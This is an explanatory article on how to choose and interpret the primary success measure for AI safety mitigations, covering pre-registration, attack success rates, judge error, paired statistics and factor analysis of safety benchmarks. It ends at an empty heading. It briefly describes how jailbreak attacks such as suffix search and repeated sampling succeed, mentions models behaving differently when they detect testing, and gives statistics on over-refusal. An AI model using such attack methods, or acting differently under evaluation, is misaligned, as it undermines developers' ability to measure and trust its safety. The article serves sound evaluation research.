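# Choosing the main measure of success for an AI safety mitigation

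## What is a primary success measure, and why choose it in advance?

A primary success measure is the one measurement that researchers choose, before they run a test, to decide whether a treatment worked. Drug trials have relied on this practice for decades. AI developers also have to decide whether a change worked when they try to make a model safer. A mitigation, or safety intervention, is any change to a model or the system around it that is meant to reduce a harm, such as extra training, a new system prompt, or a filter on the model's answers.

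In a hypothetical case, a team trains a chat model to resist harmful requests and compares it with the model it started from. The old model complied with 40% of the harmful requests in a standard test, and the new one complies with 10%. The new model also refuses 15% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a Linux server, up from 5%. In a multi-turn audit, where a tester holds long conversations and tries several ways round each refusal, both models give way in 30% of the conversations. One colleague could conclude from the fall in harmful compliance that the mitigation worked, while another could conclude from the audit that it didn't. They can disagree without either misreading the data because the team never decided which result would count.

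### The basic terms

An outcome is anything the mitigation may change. Here the team measured harmful compliance, over-refusal (refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful) and behaviour under a long audit. When harmful requests include deliberate attempts to get past the model's defences, researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of those attempts that produce the harmful behaviour.

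The team ultimately cares about harm to people outside the laboratory, which none of its tests measures directly. Each result is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome of interest. An explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example of biological weapons. Evaluators do not carry out attacks, so they measure whether a model supplies relevant information or shortens the planning. Proxies can become unreliable. Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result.

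The most common proxy is a benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. For example, a set of harmful prompts and a rule for grading the answers might represent "harmlessness". Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the property its makers claim to measure. Reliability is the degree to which the score would stay the same if someone repeated the measurement under other acceptable conditions, such as with a different grader or a fresh sample of prompts. A benchmark can be reliable without being valid. A list of old, widely known attacks may give the same score every time but reveal very little about new attacks.

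The primary measure determines whether a mitigation counts as a success, and secondary measures help explain that result or cover side effects. The primary measure may be one outcome or a composite index, which is a single number calculated from several outcomes by a stated rule. Each outcome in an index has a weight that sets how much it counts. Most indices allow compensation, meaning that a gain on one outcome can offset a loss on another. A gate, by contrast, is a pass/fail limit, and a mitigation that fails it is disqualified whatever its score on the primary measure.

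A recent experiment used nearly all of these devices together. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent and train mitigations for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). For each failure, the agents tried to raise an index of three to five benchmarks. A gate excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers then ran a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw while developing the mitigation, and a multi-turn audit.

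### Three uses of a score

People use safety scores to rank models, to decide whether to release one, and to find out whether a particular change had an effect. Each use requires different evidence, even if the score is the same.

To rank models, evaluators must give them all the same test. CSET similarly describes benchmarking as grading different models on a fixed set of questions. But readers can't tell from a ranking why one model is safer than another. The safer model may be larger, have different training data, or come from a company that filters its outputs.

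Whether to release a model depends on the risk that remains. Complying with 10% of harmful requests might be tolerable if the requests are for insults, but not if they are for instructions on growing pathogens. So a mitigation can work and still leave the model unfit for release, and a model can be fit for release even if its latest mitigation did nothing. Drug regulators make a similar distinction. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) treats a positive test result as one consideration alongside the clinical relevance of what the trial measured, the estimated effect and relevant evidence from elsewhere.

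To find out whether a mitigation had an effect, researchers need to run the same test on the same model without it. Chen and colleagues scored every trained model against the model before training. Without that baseline, researchers can't tell from a 10% harmful compliance rate whether the mitigation helped, because the untreated model's rate might have been 9%.

It also needs an effect size, an estimate of how much changed, together with its uncertainty. Under the current reporting standard for randomised trials, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), researchers should report the effect size and its precision for every primary and secondary outcome, and both absolute and relative figures for yes/no outcomes. The hypothetical team needs both figures because its 10-point rise in over-refusal sounds modest, but over-refusal tripled. Harmful compliance fell by 30 percentage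 points, or by three quarters. AI benchmarks need to improve here. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Likewise, the flat audit result does not establish that nothing changed, because a small audit could easily miss a real improvement. To claim "no change", the team would have to state beforehand how small a difference it regards as negligible, then show that the true difference probably lies within that range. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) did this when testing whether the software wrapped around a model alters its measured safety, with the range set in advance at two percentage points either way.

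### Headroom closed

A 10-point gain means one thing for a model that starts at 50% and another for a model that starts at 90%. Chen and colleagues therefore report the share of the available improvement that a mitigation achieves:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untreated model's score and the optimum is the best score possible. A value of 1 means that the mitigation reached the optimum, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that the model got worse. For the hypothetical team, with each outcome turned round so that higher is safer or more helpful and the optimum is 1:

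| Outcome | Untreated model | Treated model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not complied with | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Harmless requests not refused | 0.95 | 0.85 | −2.00 |
| Audit conversations without a lapse | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The result is −2.00 because the untreated model had only 0.05 left to gain on harmless requests, and the treated model lost 0.10, twice that amount. Headroom closed cannot rise above 1, but it can fall far below −1 when the baseline is already high. A high baseline also magnifies measurement error. An error of two percentage points in the treated model's score shifts the result by 0.05 when the baseline is 0.60, and by 0.40 when the baseline is 0.95. It seems wise to print the raw scores next to headroom closed.

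### Why the choice comes before the results

A team might measure ten outcomes when its mitigation affects none of them. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of showing a success by luck, the chance that all ten correctly show no effect is 0.95^10, or about 60%. This leaves about a 40% chance of at least one false success, which the team could report as evidence that the mitigation works if it were free to choose its primary measure after seeing the results.

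The FDA gives a lower figure for ten outcomes, about 22%, because it counts only spurious benefits as false successes. A conventional two-sided test at the 5% level splits its errors between apparent benefit and apparent harm, which leaves a 2.5% chance of a spurious benefit on each outcome. Correlation between outcomes usually lowers the total too, and safety outcomes may well be correlated. Neither point justifies choosing the primary measure after seeing the results.

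Trying many mitigations has a similar effect to trying many outcomes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score of their best automated method is biased upwards, because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores and so partly reflects good luck.

The FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), which an international body wrote to harmonise practice in Europe, Japan and the United States, advises that a trial should generally have only one primary variable. This should be the variable that gives the most relevant and convincing evidence on the trial's main objective. Investigators should name it in the protocol and explain why they chose it. Changing it after they learn who received which treatment is "almost always" unacceptable, because the resulting bias is hard to assess.

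The primary outcome needs a precise definition. In the FDA text's example, even "mortality" is ambiguous, because investigators could compare the proportion of patients alive on a fixed date or the whole pattern of survival over a period. The checklist from Hopewell and colleagues therefore includes the specific measurement, how to express the change, how to aggregate the results, and the time point. "Attack success rate" is at least as ambiguous. A developer would have to state which attacks it covers, how many attempts are allowed per request, who or what grades the answers, and after how many turns of conversation.

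Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those planned without disclosing the change. Investigators may drop the planned primary outcome, demote it to a secondary one, or add a new outcome. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, comparing each report with the protocol or registry entry that preceded the trial. Although all five journals endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines, investigators had correctly reported only 76% of the planned primary outcomes and had added 365 undeclared outcomes, an average of more than five per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 needed a correction letter, though most of the discrepancies were less serious than a changed primary outcome. The audit did not try to establish how many medical conclusions would have been different, but it did show that a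 written plan does little to prevent outcome switching unless somebody compares it with the report.

### What pre-registration can and cannot fix

Pre-registration means filing a dated copy of that plan before the study begins. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template in which researchers state the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, such as a minimum effect size. They also report how many prompts and models they tried during development. Readers should know this because a researcher who settled on the fifteenth version of a prompt may have chosen it for producing the expected result, though the researcher has not necessarily done anything wrong.

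*Safety Under Scaffolding* calls the practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation" and reports that the choice of scoring method alone could create or reverse an apparent safety finding. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a workable example, however. The researchers piloted their protocol on 14 existing models, registered it, and then ran the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards. They could not have seen that model's results before registering because it did not yet exist. A developer could similarly register the measure before training the final version of a mitigation.

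CONSORT allows investigators to change a pre-specified outcome if they report the change and give the reason, and Goldacre and colleagues counted openly declared changes as correct reporting. This flexibility is useful because pre-specified outcomes "can be suboptimal or wrong", as journal editors objected in a reply that appears in *COMPare*. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what language models leave out of medical answers, provides an example of open disclosure in AI research. It includes a table comparing each registered analysis with the one the researchers ran, which shows that they added a system prompt the plan had excluded and never carried out one of the planned checks.

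But registration protects only against choosing the measure to suit the results, not against choosing a bad measure. If the hypothetical team had registered single-turn harmful compliance, it could honestly report success even if users who persist for several turns still got harmful answers as often as before.

### One score or an index?

A single outcome makes it clear to everyone what is being claimed. If a team set out to reduce compliance with harmful requests, it should test that, and a sceptic can repeat the test and get a clear answer. But a single score covers very little. A model that refused every request, harmful or not, would get the best possible score on harmful compliance and be useless.

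The main reason to use an index is that it can reflect that failure. But somebody must decide how much each outcome matters, and no experiment can determine how many refused chemistry students would be an acceptable trade for one prevented poisoning. In the hypothetical case, an equal-weight average of the three raw changes shows a gain of about 7 percentage points. If over-refusal counts three times as much as harmful compliance, the gain disappears. Averaging headroom closed instead, with the same data and the same nominal weights, gives −0.42, a clear failure.

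Defenders of an index can fairly reply that choosing a single outcome also assigns weights, one to that outcome and zero to everything else, and that an index at least lets others see and dispute the weights. Existing guidance leans towards separate measurement but does not rule out an index. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a complex property separately, but say a combined measure can help when no single one is adequate. The FDA text accepts a composite in trials on similar grounds, provided that investigators fix the formula beforehand.

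## What does one benchmark score say about a mitigation?

A single benchmark score takes few resources to produce and is easy to repeat, because one set of prompts and one grading rule can cover thousands of answers. Developers can pre-register it in a few lines, which leaves them little room to reinterpret a disappointing result. Combining benchmarks does not guarantee a more dependable result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* estimated the reliability of a four-benchmark composite at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty interval from 0 to 0.88.

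These advantages depend on everyone producing the score the same way. In late 2024, testing bodies from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to the software that read the answers and to limits on answer length, according to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an early forum post about the scaffolding study. Harmlessness is harder to grade than the questions in that benchmark, which each have one correct answer.

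### From prompt to number

To produce a score, evaluators choose the prompts, set the conditions under which the model answers, judge each answer, decide what counts as a failure, and average the results. Each of these choices can change the score even if the model stays the same.

A benchmark's prompts should represent the harm the developer wants to reduce, but some do not. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 "harmful" prompts that another team had written to test jailbreaks against the usage policies of large AI providers. One prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten are about political activities. Complying with one of those ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy, but seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Yet the original team had reported attack success above 80% in this category and presented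 it as a failure of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to follow the policy. A mitigation could lower that rate by making the model refuse ordinary questions, and the benchmark would count those refusals as improved safety.

Well-chosen prompts still cover only the harms that somebody thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks defined in advance, such as toxicity or a fixed list of jailbreaks. It classed only two as able to reveal risks that nobody had anticipated. About 89% use fixed data, and 68% rely on single-turn exchanges, which would have missed the lapses in the hypothetical team's multi-turn audit. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand, stopped sampling once new ones showed no new patterns, and regard their counts as indicative.

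Using a narrow set of familiar attacks is less of a problem when testing a mitigation than when claiming that a model is safe. A team that set out to block a known jailbreak should test that jailbreak. But the result may not carry over to other jailbreaks, and a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks puts no upper limit on the success rate of attackers who adapt.

What a score shows also depends on how the prompts were selected. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on material that was easy to obtain. They give the example of exam questions written for students without calculators. These questions use convenient numbers, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles awkward ones. Jailbreaks copied from public lists are probably biased in a similar way, towards attacks that developers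 already know about.

Next, the model answers under particular settings, including a system prompt, a length limit and a temperature (which controls how random its choice of words is). *Safety Under Scaffolding* excluded 625 empty answers, 519 of which had reached the length limit. Another evaluator might have counted them as failures, or even as refusals.

The way a scoring program extracts answers from a model's responses can change a result by more than most mitigations do. On BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, Llama 4 tended to reason at length before it chose an option, and the program sometimes recorded an option mentioned along the way as the final choice. When the researcher set the program to take the last valid answer in each response, the model's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 93.0%.

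Some answers contain no readable choice. Counting them as unsafe makes sense if an unreadable answer would be a failure in use, and leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to study the model's inclinations. The choice of rule can reverse the direction of a measured effect. In tests of Gemini 3 Pro inside ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, measured safety on the multiple-choice benchmarks fell by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe and rose by 0.6 points when they were left out.

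Open-ended answers need a judge, which may be a person, a keyword search or another language model. An earlier version of the same study used a keyword search for signs of refusal. Over 11,622 answers, the keyword search agreed with a language-model judge at a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. One result for DeepSeek V3.2 changed from a fall of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6.

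Language-model judges also make mistakes. In the study, the judges Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict on 94.7% of 3,451 scored records. They disagreed on the other 5.3%, which is larger than many improvements a developer would like to detect. The effect on the average may be smaller, because disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel.

Once answers have been judged, someone has to decide how bad one must be to count as a failure. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks use a pass/fail rate as their only or main result. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Under a pass/fail rule, a mitigation that removes fifty insults but leaves five usable poison recipes looks far better than one that removes the five recipes but leaves the fifty insults. A severity scale would help, but nobody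 may know whether the step from 1 to 2 represents as much harm as the step from 4 to 5, so halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm, as Yu and colleagues point out.

The last step in computing a benchmark score is usually a plain average over prompts. This gives every prompt the same weight, although real users ask for some kinds of harmful content far more often than others.

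### The same questions without the answer options

An experiment in *Safety Under Scaffolding* shows how much the form of a question can matter. The researcher prepared 220 items in two versions, one multiple-choice and one open-ended. Five models answered both versions of every item, once through a direct call and once through a scaffold that put the whole question to the model three times and combined the answers, for a total of 4,400 answers.

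Three of the benchmarks concerned safety: BBQ, TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions) and a set of questions on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Two were controls with no safety content: MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and a test of facts about AI systems. The percentages below are the shares of safe answers on the safety benchmarks and of correct answers on the controls.

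| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open question | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI facts (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The scaffold made almost no difference to the pooled results. On the multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. On the open questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

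Models scored as safer on the open-ended version than on the multiple-choice version, but different scoring methods could explain some or all of the gap. A program extracted the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones and may have been lenient. The format may also have affected sycophancy, since the multiple-choice version puts the agreeable answer in front of the model.

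The controls are evidence against the judge being equally lenient everywhere, because that would have raised the control scores too, and neither rose. However, the judge had a separate rubric for each benchmark and could have been lenient about sycophancy but strict about facts. The AI-facts control is also weak evidence, because it has only ten items and its uncertainty interval runs from −16 to +15 points. An automated check of 30 open BBQ answers found no lenient verdicts, but the researcher acknowledges that a blind re-score by people would be a better check. The researcher fixed the design before collecting the data but calls the experiment exploratory.

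The figures for multiple-choice BBQ have changed since the first report. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* gave 83.0% and a gap of 16.2 points, while the October 2026 version of the paper gives 94.3% and 4.8 points. The other four rows are the same in both.

If both versions of a model answer in the same format, the format's effect on their scores cancels out of the comparison if it is equal for both. In this experiment, removing the answer options had very unequal effects. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 42.1% to 75.0% and GPT-5.2 only from 57.1% to 60.0%, which reversed their order. A treated model and its untreated original are presumably more alike than models from two companies, so the distortion may be smaller, though the experiment did not test this. A developer whose mitigation used multiple-choice training data would be wise to check it with open questions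 too.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate, just as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival in a wider population of patients. It estimates the chance that an attack succeeds, given a definition of success, a population of harmful goals, and rules about what the attacker may do. Comparing two rates is meaningful if the underlying quantities are comparable (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails the first condition, however many patients were in the trial. The researchers argue that AI papers often make comparisons of this kind.

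A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 reported success rates of 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient and 89% for Generation Exploitation. Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for a string of characters to add to the harmful request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. But Greedy Coordinate Gradient had only one answer per request, while Generation Exploitation drew 392, eight from each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one.

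The number of attempts matters because small chances accumulate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

With a 1% chance of success per attempt (p) and 392 attempts (K), the chance of at least one success is 98%. To test the effect of repetition alone, the researchers sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, 50 times each, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts, although the judges were not identical. So a good part of the success credited to clever attacks may have come from repeated attempts.

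A developer who runs the same protocol on the treated and untreated models avoids the mismatch, but still has to choose the number of attempts per request. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 20 out of 100 requests to one model and never on the rest. Against a second model, each attempt has a one in five chance of success, whatever the request. Both models have a single-attempt success rate of 20%, but with 50 attempts per request, the first stays at 20% and the second reaches almost 100%. The researchers saw a milder form of this in their own experiments, where raising the temperature left the single-attempt rate near 20% over most of the range while the best-of-49 rate rose. A mitigation that makes a model's refusals less consistent could therefore look harmless on one attempt but make the model much more vulnerable to persistent users.

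Judges create a subtler problem. Let α be the true share of harmful answers. The rate that an imperfect judge reports will on average be:

(share of harmful answers caught × α) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − α))

Two systems may both give harmful answers half the time. If the judge flags 90% of the first system's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, that system's measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. If the judge flags 76% of the second system's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, so the 14-point gap can't be detected from its overall accuracy.

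Mitigations can easily cause this error because they often change how a model writes. For example, training might make refusals longer and more explanatory, and a crude judge may mistake the explanation for partial compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two kinds of judge often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. The researchers recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for each system. For a mitigation, this means having people check samples of answers from both the treated and the untreated model.

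Comparisons between organisations are even harder. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, surveyed 373 studies and found that developers and evaluators use different threat models, attempt limits, judges and reporting conventions. They declined to compare numbers across papers when differences in protocol changed what the papers were estimating. A developer can seldom correct for such differences afterwards, because that requires a record of every individual attempt. Developers therefore have reason to treat a rival mitigation's published success rate with caution and, if possible, to rerun the rival under the same protocol. Adversarial testing can still be useful without a number, because one clear example of a dangerous answer can be worth having whatever the rate.

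### Three points on 400 prompts

Suppose that a developer has settled all of this, and an attack succeeds on 40 of 400 prompts before a mitigation and 28 afterwards. Attack success has fallen from 10% to 7%. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its random error) is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 400) ≈ 0.020

The standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from a rise of 0.9 points to a fall of 6.9, so the result is compatible with no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 10% to 7%, the developer would need about 1,350 prompts for each model.

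Many benchmark papers give readers no way to see this. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the papers they reviewed, which were published up to 2024, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Agreement between their coders was moderate, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. Yu and colleagues report that 94% of safety benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. A disclaimer doesn't help a developer judge whether a three-point difference is large or small.

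The calculation above ignores something useful, which is that both models received the same prompts. Some requests are easy for any model to refuse and others trip up both versions. Comparing each prompt with itself removes this variation. The results might look like this:

| | Attack fails on treated model | Attack succeeds on treated model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack failed on untreated model | 356 | 4 |
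| Attack succeeded on untreated model | 16 | 24 |

Only the 20 prompts with a changed result carry information about the difference. With b prompts that improved, c that got worse, and n in total, the standard error is:

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(20 − 12² / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.011

The interval now runs from a fall of 0.8 points to a fall of 5.2 points, which excludes zero. The averages are still 10% and 7%, and the developer has tested no extra prompts.

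Pairing helps more when the two models respond more consistently. If 32 prompts had improved and 20 had got worse, the net change would still be 12, but the standard error would be 1.8 points and the interval would include zero again. Readers can't work this out from two averages, so developers should publish the result for each prompt.

The same thing happened with real data in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The ReAct scaffold lowered measured safety by 0.8 points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gave an interval from −1.7 to +0.2, whereas keeping each item's answers together gave −1.2 to −0.2. Pairing therefore made a very small effect detectable, though 0.8 points may still be too little to matter. Pairing does not make the measure more valid. If the judge favours one model's style, more data will only narrow the interval around a biased estimate.

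### No failures in 300 trials

When a test records no failures, the usual formula for the standard error returns zero, so it doesn't show how uncertain the result is. The developer can instead calculate the highest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of a clean result. If the failure rate is p, the chance of 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A perfect score on 300 prompts is therefore compatible with a model that fails once in every hundred. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of trials.

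Whether a 1% failure rate is tolerable depends on the harm and on how often people make such requests. Over a million requests, it would mean 10,000 harmful answers. If failures occur at random on each attempt, someone who tries the same request 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1%, the developer would need around 3,000 trials without a failure. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million.

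These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests provide much less evidence than 300 different requests, since a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others. If the model without the mitigation also passes all 300 trials, the same limit applies to it, and the benchmark can't show a difference between the two versions. The developer then needs harder prompts, or many more of them, to find out whether the mitigation had any effect.

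## Do safety scores measure one property or several?

A developer who has scores from several safety benchmarks could average them. If the benchmarks all measure one property, the average should estimate it better than any single score, because their errors partly cancel. If they measure different properties, two models with the same average may fail in different ways.

Psychologists have long asked this question about tests of intelligence and personality. AI researchers have recently used two of their methods, item response theory and factor analysis, to find out what safety benchmarks have in common.

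### How the two methods work

A raw pass rate treats every prompt alike. Item response theory instead estimates how difficult each prompt is and how sharply it separates one model from another. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model passes a prompt is:

P(pass) = sigmoid(a(θ − b))

A model passes a prompt when it gives the answer that the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request. θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b and a are the prompt's difficulty and discrimination. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. "Ability" is a technical term here, and on a refusal benchmark it may only mean readiness to refuse.

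Discrimination sets how quickly the chance of passing rises with ability. For a prompt with b = 0 and a = 2, the chance rises from 12% for a model at θ = −1 to 88% for a model at θ = 1. With a = 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%, so the prompt distinguishes the two models much less well. Researchers estimate all these quantities together from a table of which models passed which prompts.

The method helps distinguish between two explanations for uneven results. Models may fail more prompts about weapons than about harassment because the weapons prompts are harder. One ability can then account for the results, since a model that passes the hard prompts will usually pass the easy ones too. But if some models pass mainly the weapons prompts and others mainly the harassment prompts, the statistical model needs at least two abilities to explain the results.

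Factor analysis addresses the same question for whole benchmarks. Researchers calculate how strongly scores on each pair of benchmarks correlate across many models, then look for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would reproduce those correlations. If scores on all the benchmarks rose and fell together, one factor would be enough.

### Eight benchmarks and at least two properties

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 chat models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score for every retained prompt.

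One factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities and fitted poorly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that researchers usually want below 0.06, was 0.32. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three-factor solution grouped the benchmarks like this:

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard pointing the opposite way |
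| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Refusal strictness and contextual harm overlapped considerably, at 0.65.

For someone testing a mitigation, the most important result is that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give higher scores for refusing harmful requests, and abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and abilities on it correlate with those on the other two at between −0.67 and −0.77. Much of the difference between models seems to come from how readily they refuse, rather than how well they tell the two kinds of request apart.

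This makes a plain average of the three benchmarks hard to interpret, because the scores partly cancel out. The mean correlation across the three pairs of benchmarks is −0.18. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, the mean rose to 0.78, and a 25-question test tracked the models' ranking on the composite much better (a correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.79). The reversed version is statistically more coherent, but it gives a model credit for refusing harmless requests, which few developers would want. Coherence can show that the scores reflect one tendency, but the developer still has to decide whether more of that tendency is good.

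The evidence against a single factor is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of factors. One standard test retained three factors and a variant of it retained two. An analysis of the individual answers also favoured two on one criterion, and adding a third factor improved prediction less than half as much as adding the second had. RMSEA never met the usual threshold for good fit, a known problem when there are few benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

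The names of the factors may also be misleading. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal of harmful requests, yet it shares a factor with TruthfulQA. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight that use string matching to grade answers, which may partly explain why they group together.

Some wider evidence supports that suspicion. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They adapted the social-science ideas of convergent validity (tests of the same concept should agree with one another) and discriminant validity (they should agree less with tests of other concepts). In some cases, benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same task structure or score format, ranked models more similarly than benchmarks for the same concept did. This fits the large effects of answer format in the scaffolding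 study.

The paper also found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly, so even "bias" or "refusal" may be too broad a label for a single score. A weak correlation doesn't show whether either benchmark is flawed, though, because two teams can define bias differently and each measure their own version well.

### Inside a single benchmark

A developer might drop the average and rely on one refusal benchmark instead. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether that benchmark's score would measure one property. They examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted at Stanford that averages scores from five benchmarks. Four of the five could plausibly measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

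Three of these four were saturated, meaning that almost every model passed almost every prompt, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. Only results on HarmBench, where the average was 0.67, still varied enough among the leaderboard's models for an analysis of individual prompts.

The HarmBench data covered 81 models and 398 prompts. Two language models had graded each answer on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a pass only when both gave full marks. They then hid a fifth of the results, fitted statistical models to the rest, and checked how well each predicted the hidden results. They repeated this with five different splits of the data.

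The main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the statistical model assigned to the actual outcome. A lower log-loss means better predictions.

| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|
| One factor, two parameters per prompt | 0.470 |
| One factor, equal discrimination for all prompts | 0.330 |
| One factor, with a minimum pass rate for each prompt | 0.322 |
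| Two to ten factors, with no grouping set in advance | 0.282–0.287 |
| Three factors, one for each type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven factors, one for each subject | 0.255 |

The three types of request are direct harmful requests, harmful requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The three-factor model had a log-loss of 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best one-factor model. This means the typical probability given to the true result rose from about 72% to 77%. The improvement is moderate, but it appeared in all five splits. Seven factors predicted very slightly better but required many more parameters, so the exact number of factors remains uncertain.

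Copyright is the most distinct category. It correlates at only 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with scenarios, while those two correlate with each other at 0.785. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, and much less on whether it classifies a request as harmful. Copyright makes up about a quarter of the prompts, so a filter that blocked song lyrics could raise a model's HarmBench score by many points without changing its answers about weapons.

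The researchers also repeated the comparison without the copyright prompts. Separate factors for direct requests and scenarios still predicted better than one factor, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. This evidence is weaker because the one-factor baseline was the two-parameter type, which had done worst on the full data. The published fit statistics imply that it fit even the training data worse than the equal-discrimination type, which is a special case of it. That points to a problem in the fitting procedure, which may also explain some of the small advantage in the rerun.

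A comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models also tested whether HarmBench measures only one tendency to refuse. If it did, models from the two companies with the same overall ability should be equally likely to pass any given prompt, but on 13 of the 398 prompts they were not. When the researchers matched models by ability within each type of request, only one such prompt remained, as one would expect if the overall score mixes several tendencies. But the researchers acknowledge that the separate ability estimates could also have absorbed real differences between the two companies.

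These findings are limited to one set of models and to HELM's way of grading HarmBench, which differs from the benchmark's original method. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can still rank models by overall safety, and that a ranking is enough for some purposes.

### When nearly every model passes

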